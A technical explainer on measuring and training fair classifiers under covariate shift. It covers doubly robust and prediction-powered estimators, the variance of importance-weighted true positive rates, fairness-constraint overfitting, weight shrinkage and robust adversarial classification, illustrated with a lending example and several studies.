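The error in the denominator has the same formula, but without ŷ. As with simple averages, both errors are products of the two models' errors. For any one type of applicant, the correction leaves a fraction |ŵ/w − 1| of the outcome model's error. If the weight is 20% too high, the correction therefore removes 80% of that error, but if the weight is more than twice its true value, the error is larger than it would be with no correction. Such mistakes are most likely where old records are scarce, as with the fishermen.

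A valid confidence interval requires more than a consistent estimate. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, study a related problem without covariate shift, where the bias is also a product of two models' errors. Their theory allows each error to shrink as slowly as about n^(−1/4), as long as the product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). With 10,000 records, this roughly means that each error is below 0.1 and their product is below 0.01. If one model stays wrong even with unlimited data, the point estimate can still converge to the true value, but the interval may miss that value more often than it should. Rudoler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a doubly robust estimate does not guarantee correct coverage.

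Double robustness also doesn't remove large weights, and in a small sample the doubly robust estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, which the other two cannot. It doesn't help if the covariate shift assumption fails, either, because both formulas rely on it. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) calls that assumption untestable when the target has no outcomes.

### Adding predictions to weighted labels

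Fairness is hard to measure precisely even without a shift, because each rate is estimated from only part of one group. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) reports that these estimates have high variance when labels are few, and reduces the estimation error by using a calibrated model to combine the labelled data with unlabelled data.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend a similar idea to covariate shift. They start with the weighted-label estimate of the true positive rate. They then recalculate the rate twice using a model's predictions in place of the labels, once on the weighted labelled records and once on the whole dataset, weighted to represent the target. The difference between the two indicates how unrepresentative the weighted labelled records are by chance. They multiply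 this difference by a factor chosen to minimise the variance and add the result to the original estimate.

If the weights are correct, a poor prediction model makes the estimate less precise than a good one would, but it does not bias the result in large samples, and the variance is no higher than with weighted labels alone. Zou and colleagues tested this in 2,500 simulated datasets of 50,000 records each. Using the true outcome probabilities as predictions reduced the standard error most, and a random forest trained on all the covariates did almost as well. Even random noise reduced the standard error for true and false positive rates, though not for the average outcome. Noise can help because, even with constant predictions, the correction compares the acceptance rate in the weighted records with the rate in the whole dataset, which is useful information about the sample.

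These simulations were favourable to weighting. The chance of having a label was known and always between 0.2 and 0.8, so no weight was more than four times another. The target population was the labelled and unlabelled records combined, although the paper also gives an estimator for the unlabelled population alone. A lender moving to a new region would have to estimate its weights, and they may be much larger. If the weights are wrong, a correct outcome model can still keep the doubly robust estimator consistent, but this method has no such protection.

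### An application to lung cancer screening

Steingrimsson and colleagues compared the three estimators on data from two US lung cancer screening trials, with 22,920 and 17,639 participants. They trained a logistic regression on half of the larger trial to predict a lung cancer diagnosis within six years, and used the remaining records as the source. The target was everyone in the United States who met the larger trial's eligibility criteria. A sample of 219 people from a national health survey represented this population, and the survey recorded their covariates but not whether they developed cancer.

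| Estimate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trial participants, no adjustment | 0.613 | 0.327 |
| Outcome model | 0.842 | 0.591 |
| Weighted labels | 0.834 | 0.598 |
| Doubly robust | 0.841 | 0.592 |

According to the adjusted figures, the model finds many more of the cancers but also flags most of the people who will not develop one. The survey participants had smoked for longer and had more chronic illness than the trial participants, so more of them probably exceeded the model's fixed risk threshold. Group B's rates fell in the lending example for the opposite reason. The area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a model ranks people across all thresholds, hardly changed. It was 0.700 in the trials and between 0.680 and 0.704 in the target. A developer who checked only that measure would have missed the change in error rates.

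Steingrimsson and colleagues take the agreement between the estimators as a sign that the choice of outcome model and weights mattered little. Despite agreeing, all three would be wrong if trial volunteers differed from the public in some unrecorded way that affects cancer risk. Their simulations are better evidence of accuracy because they knew the true values. Across 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 people each, all three estimators were nearly unbiased, while unadjusted source figures for the various performance measures were off by 6% to 200%. They did not report results by group in either study.

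### Hospitals with no observed outcomes

The lender in the example lent to every applicant. But real lenders see repayment only from people they accepted, and hospitals see test results only for patients doctors chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses this selective labelling together with covariate shift. Their method evaluates a fixed predictor in a target population with no observed outcomes.

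They also assume that source cases with the same covariates have the same outcome probabilities whether or not they are labelled. If s(x) is the chance that a source case with covariates x has a label, each labelled record gets weight w(x)/s(x). If the old lender had accepted only one fisherman in ten, the weight on a fisherman's record would rise from 100 to 1,000. As in the doubly robust estimator, these weights multiply only residuals, which here are the differences between the observed loss and a model's prediction of it. The remaining bias again depends on products of errors.

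Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 US intensive care admissions. They trained a random forest on 1,095 patients from one hospital and used another 730 from that hospital as the source for evaluation. The targets were three hospitals with different mixes of age and ethnicity. The 26 covariates were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so they could calculate the true error. They also simulated which source patients had labels (about 30%) and made labels progressively scarcer among older patients, who were at higher risk. They ran 20 simulations at each of eight levels of selection.

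Their estimator had the least bias in all three target hospitals. The doubly robust method from *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022), which corrects for the shift but not for selective labelling, overestimated the error in every target hospital, and by more as selection strengthened. But on root-mean-square error, which also counts variance, the doubly robust method did about as well as their estimator in one hospital, and a method that corrected only for selective labelling did about as well in another. The results for the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

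In a separate simulation with five normal covariates, 1,000 source cases and 4,000 target cases, Ulichney and Coston moved the target mean up to two standard deviations from the source mean. At two standard deviations, the usual formula gives the 1,000 source cases an effective sample size of only 18, even if all are labeled. Both their estimator and plain weighting were roughly unbiased, but theirs had lower root-mean-square error, especially for larger shifts. However, the simulated outcomes had little noise, so a good model left small residuals, whereas repayment is either 0 or 1, and even a perfect outcome model leaves large residuals for many applicants.

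The researchers also used real laboratory results for four conditions, including low blood oxygen and signs of heart damage. For some conditions, the estimated error differed substantially between hospitals. The researchers could not check these estimates against the true error, because nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been.

All these experiments measured a predictor's average error over a whole hospital. Ulichney and Coston suggest applying the method to subgroups to assess fairness. Since it works with any fixed loss function, a developer could also use it to assess equal opportunity, by estimating the averages of ŷy and y within each group and dividing the first by the second. Each group would contain fewer records than the whole hospital, so the estimates would be noisier than those in the experiments.

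### Training without weights still requires a target constraint

Ge and colleagues showed that a correctly specified outcome model can learn g from the old records without weights. The lender can then minimise mistakes in any region by accepting everyone with g above 0.5. However, the fairness of this rule can still differ between regions. In the example, its gap is zero in the old region and 0.17 in the new one, although g is the same in both.

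This classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the old records, so a training method that checked the constraint there would not correct it. The lender has to calculate the constraint with the new applicants' covariates. If it knows g, it can do this without weights by using the outcome-model formula.

For instance, the lender could raise group B's true positive rate to 0.80, matching group A's, by also accepting a random 46% of group B applicants without a steady income. The 46% depends on the new region's mix, in which 30% of group B applicants have a steady income and 70% don't. In the old region, the same policy would give group B a true positive rate of 0.89, which is 0.09 higher than group A's. In the new region, the policy satisfies equal opportunity but moves further from equalized odds, because it raises group B's false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.51, compared with 0.20 for group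 A. The lender can calculate all of this before anyone in the new region repays a loan, but only as accurately as it knows g.

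## Why does a fairness constraint make the variance of weighting worse?

Rezaei and colleagues wrote that importance weighting for fair prediction "may suffer from a similar issue" to the high variance of ordinary importance weighting. They didn't explain why, but it follows from how few records a true positive rate uses. Group B's true positive rate averages only over old applicants who belong to group B and repaid, whereas the lender's overall error rate averages over all its old records. Uneven weights reduce the effective size of that small sample further.

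### The variance of a weighted true positive rate

Suppose the old region has m repayers in a group. The weighted-label estimate of the group's true positive rate is:

T̂ = Σ wᵢŷᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over those m repayers. Subtracting the true rate T gives:

T̂ − T = Σ wᵢ(ŷᵢ − T) / Σ wᵢ

Write E₁ for the source average over the group's repayers. In a large sample the denominator is close to m × E₁[w]. The terms in the numerator average zero, because T equals E₁[wŷ] / E₁[w]. The variance is therefore approximately:

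Var(T̂) ≈ E₁[w²(ŷ − T)²] / (m × E₁[w]²)

If the weights are unrelated to the classifier's decisions among these repayers, this simplifies to:

Var(T̂) ≈ T(1 − T) × κ / m, where κ = E₁[w²] / E₁[w]²

Here κ is the second moment of the weights after rescaling them to average 1 among the group's repayers. The weighted rate is as precise as an unweighted rate from m/κ repayers, which is the effective sample size of that subset alone. The two groups have separate records, so the variances of their rates add:

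Var(T̂_A − T̂_B) ≈ T_A(1 − T_A)κ_A/m_A + T_B(1 − T_B)κ_B/m_B

The group with fewer repayers usually contributes most of the total. *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness (C3F)* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) states a bound with the same dependence for a different group rate, the share of people whose true label falls inside a prediction set. The margin in that bound grows with the square root of the group's second moment divided by its number of records. The proof is brief, and the paper includes no experiments.

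The simplified formula can underestimate the variance. In the worked example, group B's accepted repayers have weight 0.6 and its refused repayers have weight 1.4. The full formula gives a variance of 0.338/m, compared with 0.274/m from the simplified one, because the refused repayers have both larger weights and larger deviations from T (0.63 compared with 0.37). This tends to happen when the new region has more of the creditworthy people whom the classifier refuses, which is also when equal opportunity is most at risk.

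### An example with 2,000 records

Suppose the lender has 2,000 old records, 15% of them from group B, and 20% of each group repaid. That gives 340 repayers in group A and 60 in group B. Suppose also that both groups have a true positive rate of 0.5, the overall error rate is 0.2, and the weights have the same second moment in every subset. That second moment is e, about 2.72, if the mean of one normal covariate shifts by one standard deviation, and e⁴, about 54.6, if it shifts by two.

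| Second moment | Group B's 60 repayers are worth | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weights) | 60 | 0.070 | 0.009 |
| e | 22 | 0.115 | 0.015 |
| e⁴ | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.066 |

In the middle row, group A's repayers have an effective sample size of 340/2.72 = 125, so the standard error of the gap in true positive rates is √(0.25/125 + 0.25/22) = 0.115. The lender would know its error rate to within about 0.03, but the gap only to within about 0.23. It could easily miss the gap of 0.17 in the worked example.

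In this example, weighting multiplies both standard errors by 1.65, but the fairness gap's standard error increases by a larger amount because the gap is estimated from only 3% of the records. Group B's error rate has a weight of 15% in the overall error rate, so misestimating it by 0.20 changes the total by only 0.03. The same mistake can change the fairness gap by the full 0.20, because the gap counts both groups' rates equally.

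Reducing the standard error of the gap to 0.02 would take about 25,000 records without weights, 67,000 if the weights have a second moment of e, and 1.3 million if it is e⁴. The last row of the table is only a rough guide, because the approximation is unreliable when a rate is estimated from about one effective case.

The estimated gap is also too large on average when the true gap is small, because taking the absolute value makes errors in either direction look like unfairness. With a standard error of 0.115, a classifier with no true gap would have an average estimated gap of about 0.09.

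Equalized odds also constrains the false positive rate, which has to be estimated for group B from 240 defaulters. If the weights have a second moment of e, the effective sample size is only about 88. Demographic parity is less demanding because it compares acceptance rates, which can be measured on new applicants without labels or weights. With 2,000 new applicants, 15% of them from group B, and acceptance rates near 0.5, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates between the groups is 0.031, regardless of the size of the shift.

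### What a noisy constraint does to training

Estimation errors in a training objective have a limited effect. If every candidate classifier's estimated error rate is within 0.015 of its true rate, the candidate with the lowest estimate has a true error rate at most 0.03 above that of the best candidate. Estimation errors in a constraint, however, change which classifiers the lender may choose.

Suppose the lender allows an estimated gap of up to 0.05. With a standard error of 0.115, a classifier with no true gap passes 34% of the time, and one with a true gap of 0.17 passes 12% of the time. Without weights, they would pass 52% and 4% of the time. With weights, the lender will often discard fair classifiers and sometimes accept unfair ones.

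Training makes this worse because it searches through many candidates. If 20 classifiers each have a true gap of 0.17 and their estimation errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes the constraint. In practice the chance is lower, because all the estimates use the same records and so their errors are correlated. But an optimiser selects the most accurate classifier that satisfies the estimated constraint. If the accurate classifiers tend to be unfair, it will tend to select one whose estimated gap is small by chance.

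Large weights can let the optimiser satisfy the fairness constraint by changing a single decision. Suppose that one of group B's 60 repayers is a seasonal fisherman with weight 100 and the other 59 have weights of 0.9. The fisherman then carries 65% of the repayers' total weight, although fishermen make up only 10% of the new region. Accepting or refusing him changes group B's estimated true positive rate by 0.65. If fishermen repay as often as everyone else, 94% of samples of 60 repayers contain none, and in those samples the constraint does not cover fishermen at all.

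A classifier can overfit a fairness constraint even without weights. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) warn that we should expect a classifier that satisfies a constraint on its training data to violate it slightly on new data from the same population. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this with neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The difference between training and test unfairness was largest when training data were scarce, and it was twice as large with some fairness methods as with ordinary training.

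Their theory for equalized odds depends on the size of the smallest subset of people who share both a group and a label. If that subset has s members, changing one record changes the measured unfairness by at most 2/(s + 2), which is about 0.03 for s = 60. The fisherman's record can change it by about 20 times as much, so a bound based only on the number of records does not hold for weighted data.

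*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) gives an example from Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. A constraint for Black people relied on 345 positive training examples and 42 positive validation examples. One constrained method had much lower violations than unconstrained training on the training and validation sets, but it improved neither the violation nor the error on the test set. In another problem, with 16 constraints on different regions, violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 in testing. Training and test results were much more similar on larger datasets.

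Cotter and colleagues propose an algorithm that fits the classifier on a training set and uses a separate validation set to decide how heavily to penalise violations of each constraint. In their theory, the extra violation on new data depends on the size of the validation set and the number of constraints, however complex the classifier is. This greatly reduces overfitting but doesn't reduce the noise in the validation estimate. If the lender holds back half its records for validation, they include 30 repayers from group B. Their effective sample size is 11 when the second moment of the weights is e, and the standard error of the gap rises to 0.16.

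Holding back data may also fail with large networks. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) applied fairness penalties to a holdout set in medical imaging and face recognition, and fairness on the test set got worse every time. The paper suggests that the networks overfitted the penalty. But it measured fairness by differences in AUC (the area under the ROC curve), and these grew slightly even on the holdout set. The penalties were therefore partly optimizing something other than the AUC differences, so the result is weaker evidence of overfitting.

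### Safety margins and refusing to answer

How far a trained classifier misses a fairness constraint depends on the constraint's sampling variance. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) studies constraints of the form "the average of g is at most zero", where g depends on the classifier and the record. It proves that when training enforces such a constraint on a sample of n records, the resulting classifier's true average of g is approximately normal in large samples, with mean zero and variance Var(g)/n. The classifier therefore violates the true constraint for about half of all training samples. The proof assumes smooth functions, a single best classifier, and a constraint that actually restricts the choice. It covers only unweighted averages, but importance weighting increases the variance of the average.

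A natural remedy is to add a safety margin. To satisfy the constraint with probability 1 − α, training can require:

average of g + z × (its standard error) ≤ 0

Here z is the 1 − α quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for 95%). Xue and colleagues replace this with a robust constraint that is nearly equivalent in large samples and easier to optimise.

In the example, suppose the lender will tolerate a true gap of up to 0.15. Without weights, the margin is 0.115, so the estimated gap must be at most 0.035. With weights whose second moment is e, the margin is 0.19, so a classifier would fail even if its estimated gap were zero. The only classifiers that could pass would have true positive rates near 0 or 1, where T(1 − T) is small and the margin shrinks. Refusing everyone would pass, since its gap and its estimated standard error are both zero.

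Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, designed an algorithm, Shifty, that can decline to return a classifier. It assumes that only the proportions of some demographic attribute change, such as race, while everything else stays the same within each category. The user supplies the new proportions or a range for each one. If the aim is to keep the false positive rate for women below 20%, Shifty calculates an upper confidence bound:

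(1/N) Σ φᵢŷᵢ + t × s/√N

N is the number of women in the held-out data whose true label is negative. The weight φ corrects the mix of races among them. s is the standard deviation of φŷ, and t comes from Student's t distribution. If the bound exceeds 20%, Shifty returns "No Solution Found".

A small group or uneven weights make Shifty more conservative, because its bound depends on the size and spread of the relevant subset. But the t-based bound is exact only for normally distributed quantities, and φŷ is not normally distributed, since it is often zero and occasionally large. If the sample misses the largest weights, the result will look safer than it is, which is also a problem with the effective sample size.

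### Why missing target labels make the noise harder to manage

If the lender had labels from the new region, it could check its chosen classifier there. With a hundred group B repayers, it could estimate their true positive rate with a standard error of 0.05. Without those labels, the lender can estimate how noisy its estimate of the gap is, but can't tell whether this particular classifier met the fairness constraint by luck.

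Tuning the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Each cap or power applied to the weights produces a different classifier and a different estimate of the gap. If the lender chooses the setting with the smallest estimated gap, it repeats the selection that caused the problem. Weighted cross-validation on the prediction loss is no better for choosing the setting, because that loss mostly reflects the larger group. The lender can compare the result with an outcome-model estimate, which has no large weights, but this check is only as reliable as the outcome model.

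### When only one group shifts

*Fairness under Covariate Shift* introduced the term asymmetric covariate shift for cases where the covariates of one group change and those of the other do not:

q(x | B) ≠ p(x | B), q(x | A) = p(x | A), with P(y | x, a) unchanged

This can happen when the source covers group A thoroughly but contains only some kinds of people from group B. In the paper's example, large businesses buy most online advertisements, so a model that predicts clicks is trained on too few advertisements from small and medium-sized businesses, and the covariates of these smaller businesses shift more when the model is deployed.

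To see where the large weights fall, split the weight into two factors:

w(x, a) = [q(a) / p(a)] × [q(x | a) / p(x | a)]

The first factor cancels from each group's true positive rate, and the second equals 1 throughout group A. Group A's weights are therefore all equal, so κ_A = 1, and within groups only group B's weights vary. Some of group B's weights will be large if the source contains few of the group B applicants who are common in the target, though the definition doesn't require this.

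The overall effective sample size can hide this. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 2,000 records, the group proportions stay fixed and only one group shifts, with the importance weights having a second moment of e within that group.

| Group that shifts | Overall second moment | Overall effective sample size | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (15% of records) | 1.26 | 1,590 | 0.110 |
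| A (85% of records) | 2.46 | 813 | 0.079 |

When only group B shifts, the standard error of the gap is almost as large as when both groups shift, even though the overall effective sample size is still 1,590 out of 2,000 records. A shift in group A alone reduces the overall effective sample size much more, but has far less effect on the fairness estimate. A lender concerned with equal opportunity should therefore calculate κ and the effective sample size separately for each group's repayers.

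### Weighting for fairness when group membership is missing

Early work on weighting for fairness avoided the noisiest constraints by choosing a criterion that needs no target labels. In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) considered companies that enter new markets and know people's group membership in only one of the two populations. They used score parity, a version of demographic parity that requires groups to have equal average predicted scores.

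When only the source records group membership, their method, prevalence-constrained covariate shift, starts from the usual importance weights and changes them as little as possible, by minimising:

Σ |wᵢ − w(xᵢ)|

It does so under two main constraints. The weighted share of positive labels may differ by at most δ between any two groups, and each group must keep the share of the total weight that the importance weights gave it. The reasoning is that if positive labels are equally common in all groups, the scores will probably be similar across groups too. The first constraint compares weighted rates within groups, so it becomes noisy when a group is small or its weights are uneven. But it uses the whole group, which in the 2,000-record example would mean 300 people instead of 60.

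The second method, target-fair covariate shift, applies when group membership is recorded only in the target. It alternates between training a classifier with the current weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the sum of two terms. The first term is the classifier's importance-weighted loss on the source. The second is a fairness term, λ times the squared differences between groups' average scores in the target. The fairness term uses no labels or importance weights, so large weights don't make it noisier.

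Coston and colleagues tested both methods with logistic regression. The first task was to predict which Americans would have above-median healthcare costs, using a 2015 national survey. The source was people earning below the national median of $21,000, the target was everyone else, and the groups combined race and sex. The second task was to predict repayment of mobile phone loans in one East African country from data in another, with groups defined by age and sex. The loan data were modelled on a lender's real records. The gap shown is the largest difference between any two groups' rates of positive predictions in the target.

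| Training method | Health costs: AUC | Health costs: gap | Loans: AUC | Loans: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.799 | 0.302 | 0.642 | 0.081 |
| Importance weights | 0.786 | 0.211 | 0.639 | 0.072 |
| Fairness correction on the source only | 0.799 | 0.185 | 0.640 | 0.077 |
| Prevalence-constrained | 0.788 | 0.143 | 0.630 | 0.033 |
| Target-fair | 0.708 | 0.034 | 0.639 | 0.044 |

Both new methods reduced the gap more than the alternatives did. The target-fair method lost a lot of accuracy on health costs because the researchers set λ to 100 to show how much parity it could achieve. Importance weights alone slightly lowered AUC in both tasks, so there is no evidence here that weighting improved prediction. Splitting by income may also make the support condition harder to satisfy, since the covariates included a poverty category.

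The results tables don't report variation between runs or samples, so they can't show how stable the weighted methods were. They also don't cover equal opportunity.

### Shrinking population corrections

A more recent proposal is to correct only part of the way. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, studied a simpler shift, in which only the proportions of two groups change and P(x, y | a) stays fixed. Let π be the minority's share of the target and λ the share of the total weight that it receives in training. Full importance weighting sets λ = π. With n₁ minority and n₀ majority records, they proved that the expected excess loss in the target is at most:

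C₁(λ − π)² + C₂[λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀]

The first term is the bias from training for the wrong mixture, and the second is the variance. The value of λ that minimises this bound lies between the minority's share of the target and its share of the training data. It moves closer to the training share when the minority sample is small or when similar models suit both groups. The constants C₁ and C₂ are usually unknown, so Asiaee and Aryan recommend choosing λ by cross-validation.

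The first test of this used simulated data with 2,000 records and 50 features. The minority made up 10% of the training data and half of the target data. The best λ, about 0.30, gave a log loss of 0.542, compared with 0.551 without weights and 0.556 with full weights. These differences are small next to the standard deviations of about 0.04 across the 20 runs.

A harder test used the Adult data, with women making up 1% of the training records and half of the target records. Full weighting gives each woman a weight of 50, so 200 training records have an effective sample size of about 8. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the log loss over 20 runs.

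| Training records | No weights | Full weights | Shrunk weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.416 ± 0.020 | 0.432 ± 0.029 | 0.417 ± 0.027 |
| 500 | 0.409 ± 0.009 | 0.427 ± 0.034 | 0.407 ± 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.405 ± 0.006 | 0.417 ± 0.023 | 0.403 ± 0.006 |

Shrinking the weights worked clearly better than full weighting, but hardly better than no weighting. With 200 records, there were only about two women to divide among three cross-validation folds, so at least one fold would have had none.

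Asiaee and Aryan also argue that a poor correction can distort how fairness appears to affect accuracy. In another test on Adult, with 1,000 records of which 5% were women, adding a demographic parity penalty seemed to raise accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%. But shrunk weights without the penalty reached 77.5%, so the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points relative to this stronger baseline. The comparison makes sense in principle, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the harder test, where unweighted training on 1,000 records reached 82.3%.

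When only group proportions change, shrinkage affects the training loss but not the fairness constraint, because each group's acceptance and error rates stay the same. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use this fact to characterise demographic parity. If a classifier accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall acceptance rate can range from 40% to 80% as the groups' proportions change. The width of this range, 40 percentage points, is the demographic parity gap, so a classifier that satisfies parity has the same overall acceptance rate whatever the proportions.

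If the covariates shift within a group, shrinking the weights biases the group's rates. In the worked example, moving group B's weights halfway towards 1 changes them from 0.6 and 1.4 to 0.8 and 1.2. The estimated true positive rate rises from the correct 0.63 to 0.73, so the gap with group A appears to be 0.07 instead of 0.17. With 60 repayers, the standard error of group B's rate falls only from 0.075 to 0.064, which is far too little to offset a bias of 0.10. By this approximation, shrinking halfway would give a more accurate rate only if group B had fewer than about ten repayers.

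## How can a fair classifier be trained without weighting the source labels?

The lender can train without weights by using an outcome model, but the model's predictions are least reliable for people who were rare in the old region, such as seasonal fishermen.

Two methods use the old labels unweighted, together with the new applicants' covariates, and add a term for fairness. For applicants like fishermen, Rezaei and colleagues move predictions towards 50%, because the old records contain so little information about them, whereas *Fairness under Covariate Shift* moves predictions towards 0% or 100%.

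### Assuming the worst about the missing labels

Rezaei and colleagues extended an earlier method that has no fairness term. That method, from Liu and Ziebart's *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), is a game between a predictor and an adversary, an imaginary opponent who fills in the missing target labels. For every applicant, the predictor chooses a repayment probability P(x) and the adversary chooses its own, Q(x), where x here includes the group attribute. The predictor tries to minimise the log loss over the target, and the adversary tries to maximise it. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the label that occurs.

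If the adversary could choose any labels, the only safe prediction would be 50% for everyone. Its choices must therefore agree with certain averages in the old records. For a list of features φ(x), such as a constant, income and existing debt, the requirement is:

Σ p(x) Q(x) φ(x) = source average of y × φ(x)

If the only feature is a constant, the adversary has to match just the old region's overall repayment rate. With income added as a feature, the adversary must also match the average income of those who repaid.

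In the solution, both players choose the same probabilities, the ones with the highest entropy in the target among all that meet the requirement. The entropy of a prediction P measures its uncertainty:

H = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

It is zero when P is 0 or 1 and highest, about 0.69, when P is 50%. A small increase in P(x) changes the total entropy in proportion to q(x) × log[(1 − P)/P] and the fixed averages in proportion to p(x) × φ(x). At the optimum these two effects balance for some list of coefficients θ, which gives:

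log[P / (1 − P)] = [p(x) / q(x)] × θ·φ(x)

Here θ·φ(x) is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. Logistic regression has the same formula without the ratio p(x)/q(x), which is the inverse of the importance weight, 1/w. Where source applicants are scarce and target applicants are common, 1/w is close to zero, so the log odds are close to zero and the prediction is close to 50%. Where target applicants are scarce, predictions become very confident, since mistakes there add little to the target error.

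Suppose 80% of the old applicants repaid and the only feature is a constant. Logistic regression then predicts 80% for everyone. In the robust formula, 1/w is 0.01 for fishermen and 1.11 for everyone else, and matching the overall repayment rate requires θ = 1.25. The formula still predicts 80% for everyone else, but 50.3% for fishermen. Fishermen make up only 0.1% of the old applicants, so the adversary can give them almost any labels without noticeably changing the overall rate.

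If fishermen do repay 80% of the time, the robust prediction has a higher average log loss on them than logistic regression, 0.69 compared with 0.50. But it protects against a much larger loss if they repay only 20% of the time, when the figures are about 0.70 and 1.33.

How cautious the method is depends on the features. If the lender adds a feature that equals 1 for fishermen and 0 for everyone else, the adversary must also match the repayments of fishermen in the old data. If those data contain only one fisherman and he repaid, the method predicts a 100% chance of repayment for fishermen, unless the lender regularises. Liu and Ziebart show the same effect in two dimensions, where adding squares and products of the covariates made the target predictions more certain. With a separate feature for every type of applicant, the method would return each type's repayment rate in the old data.

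Training means finding the θ that maximises the likelihood of the target labels, which the lender does not have. It can still calculate the gradient, the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest, because the target density q(x) multiplies the ratio p(x)/q(x) and cancels. What remains is:

source average of y × φ(x) − source average of P(x) × φ(x)

Both are ordinary averages over the old records, so no fisherman's record counts as 100 records. The lender adjusts θ until the two averages agree. Since the old averages have sampling error, the lender should match them only approximately, which amounts to adding a penalty on large coefficients. The lender can set the strength of that penalty from the size of the sampling error in the source.

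The method does not require the support condition. If the old region had no fishermen, the formula gives them a well-defined but uninformative prediction of 50%.

Liu and Ziebart also prove that importance weighting is a special case of their game, in which the adversary must match, in the target, the weighted averages of the source labels. The ratio then drops out of the formula, leaving weighted logistic regression. Weighting therefore relies on the strong assumption that weighted averages from a limited sample are accurate for the target. A lender can make a weaker assumption by trusting its statistics over a range somewhat wider than the source. Liu and Ziebart warn that the robust method is "not a panacea". When logistic regression happens to extrapolate correctly, the robust method's caution only reduces accuracy.

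The caution also affects probabilities more than decisions. Dividing by w never changes the sign of the log odds, so a lender that accepts everyone above 50% accepts exactly those with θ·φ(x) > 0, and the ratio can change its decisions only by changing θ. In the example, the lender accepts every fisherman at 50.3%, just as it would at 80%.

### Adding a fairness penalty

Rezaei and colleagues add the gap in true positive rates to the game. Since they do not know who in the target would repay, they calculate the rates from the adversary's labels. Let ρ_a be the share of all target applicants who belong to group a and would repay. According to the adversary, the group's true positive rate is:

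T_a = Σ q(x, a) Q(x, a) P(x, a) / ρ_a

The sum runs over the applicants in group a. The predictor now minimises, and the adversary maximises:

target log loss + μ × (T_A − T_B)

A positive penalty weight μ penalises a higher rate in group A, and a negative one penalises a higher rate in group B.

The shares ρ_A and ρ_B are also unknown. To estimate them, Rezaei and colleagues first fit Liu and Ziebart's classifier without the penalty and add up its predictions of repayment over each group's target applicants. They then require the adversary's labels to match these estimates. For demographic parity, which doesn't depend on labels, the penalty becomes a simple constraint on the predictor. Equalized odds requires a second penalty and a second pair of estimated shares, for defaulters.

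With the penalty, the two players no longer choose the same probabilities. For group A, the prediction satisfies:

log[P / (1 − P)] = θ·φ(x) / w(x, a) + λ_A + μP / ρ_A

For group B, the last term is −μP/ρ_B and λ_B replaces λ_A. The numbers λ_A and λ_B ensure that each group has the estimated share of repayers. P appears on both sides, so there is no explicit formula for it, but within the permitted range a binary search finds it quickly. The adversary's probability then follows, again for group A:

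Q = P / [1 − (μ/ρ_A) × P(1 − P)]

For group B, −μ/ρ_B replaces μ/ρ_A. In the worked example with equally large groups, ρ_A is 0.25 and ρ_B is 0.19 in the new region. If μ is 0.25, a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to an adversarial repayment probability of 0.67 in group A and 0.38 in group B. The penalty therefore narrows the gap by giving an applicant from group B a higher prediction than one from group A with the same adversarial repayment probability.

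The full training procedure is:

1. Fit the classifier without the penalty and estimate ρ_A and ρ_B from its predictions on the new applicants.
2. Choose a value of μ, and calculate P and Q for every old and new applicant from the current θ, λ_A and λ_B.
3. Adjust θ so that the adversary's labels come closer to the old records' averages, and adjust λ_A and λ_B so that its shares of repayers come closer to the estimated ones. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same μ until the values settle.
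4. Calculate T_A − T_B from the adversary's labels. If it is not zero, choose a new μ by binary search and train again.

Only the update of θ uses labels, and it gives every source record equal weight. For a fixed μ the problem is convex, so training does not get stuck in a local optimum. Rezaei and colleagues searched for μ between −1.5 and 1.5, assuming that the estimated gap changes steadily in one direction near zero, which they call a mild assumption.

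When the search ends, the gap is zero according to the adversary's labels, but the true gap may not be. The adversary maximises the log loss plus the penalty, which is different from maximising unfairness. If the true labels meet all its requirements, the game guarantees only that:

true log loss + μ × (true T_A − true T_B) ≤ log loss under the adversary's labels

This bounds the true gap in only one direction, and the bound is loose when μ is small. The true labels usually will not meet the requirements anyway, because ρ_A and ρ_B are guesses.

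Those guesses can be systematically wrong because the model's predictions move towards 50% where it has little data. Suppose people without a steady income were so rare in the old group B that the model gave them a 50% chance of repaying instead of 20%. The estimated repayment rate for group B in the new region would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 instead of 0.38. A classifier that accepts only people with a steady income would then appear to have a true positive rate of 0.24/0.59 = 0.41 in group B instead of 0.63. The gap with group A would appear to be 0.39 instead of 0.17, so training would correct for more unfairness than there is.

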